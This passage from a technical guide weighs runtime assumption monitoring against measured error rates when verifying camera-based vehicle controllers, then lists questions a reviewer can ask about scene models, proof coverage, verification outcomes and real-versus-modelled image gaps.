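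Every proof about a real camera depends on measurement, so the practical choice is what to measure. Stating the assumptions explicitly and monitoring them gives the stronger case for a marked runway, where there are few objects and the aircraft can go around, because a violation can trigger a safe response before it causes harm. For a busy street, measuring error rates from recorded driving is more realistic, and the resulting claim should be limited to the roads and conditions in the data.

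### Questions for a reviewer

- Which objects, colours and lighting conditions does the scene model contain? Ask what the vehicle does if something else appears in view.
- Does the proof use the same renderer, image size and network version as the tests? Check that focal length, distortion, mounting angle and exposure have ranges that match the calibration report.
- Which starting poses and speeds does the proof cover, in metres, degrees and seconds, and how far does the vehicle travel within the horizon? A 1 cm cube or a two-second horizon covers very little of a landing.
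- How many verification queries finished, and with what result? The report should count proved, violated, undecided and unfinished cases separately. A random sample of cells is not enough.
- Would a controller that ignores its camera pass the same proof? If every action remains possible at every step, the result does not depend on the images.
- How did the developers measure the difference between real and modelled images? Ask for the number of photographs or flights, the poses and weather in which they recorded them, and the method they used to measure the true pose.
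- Does the stated coverage refer to pixels, images or whole flights? Check that the verification queries included the measured margin, since a margin measured afterwards does not extend a finished proof.
- What detects an image outside the bounds during operation, and has anyone tested the response?
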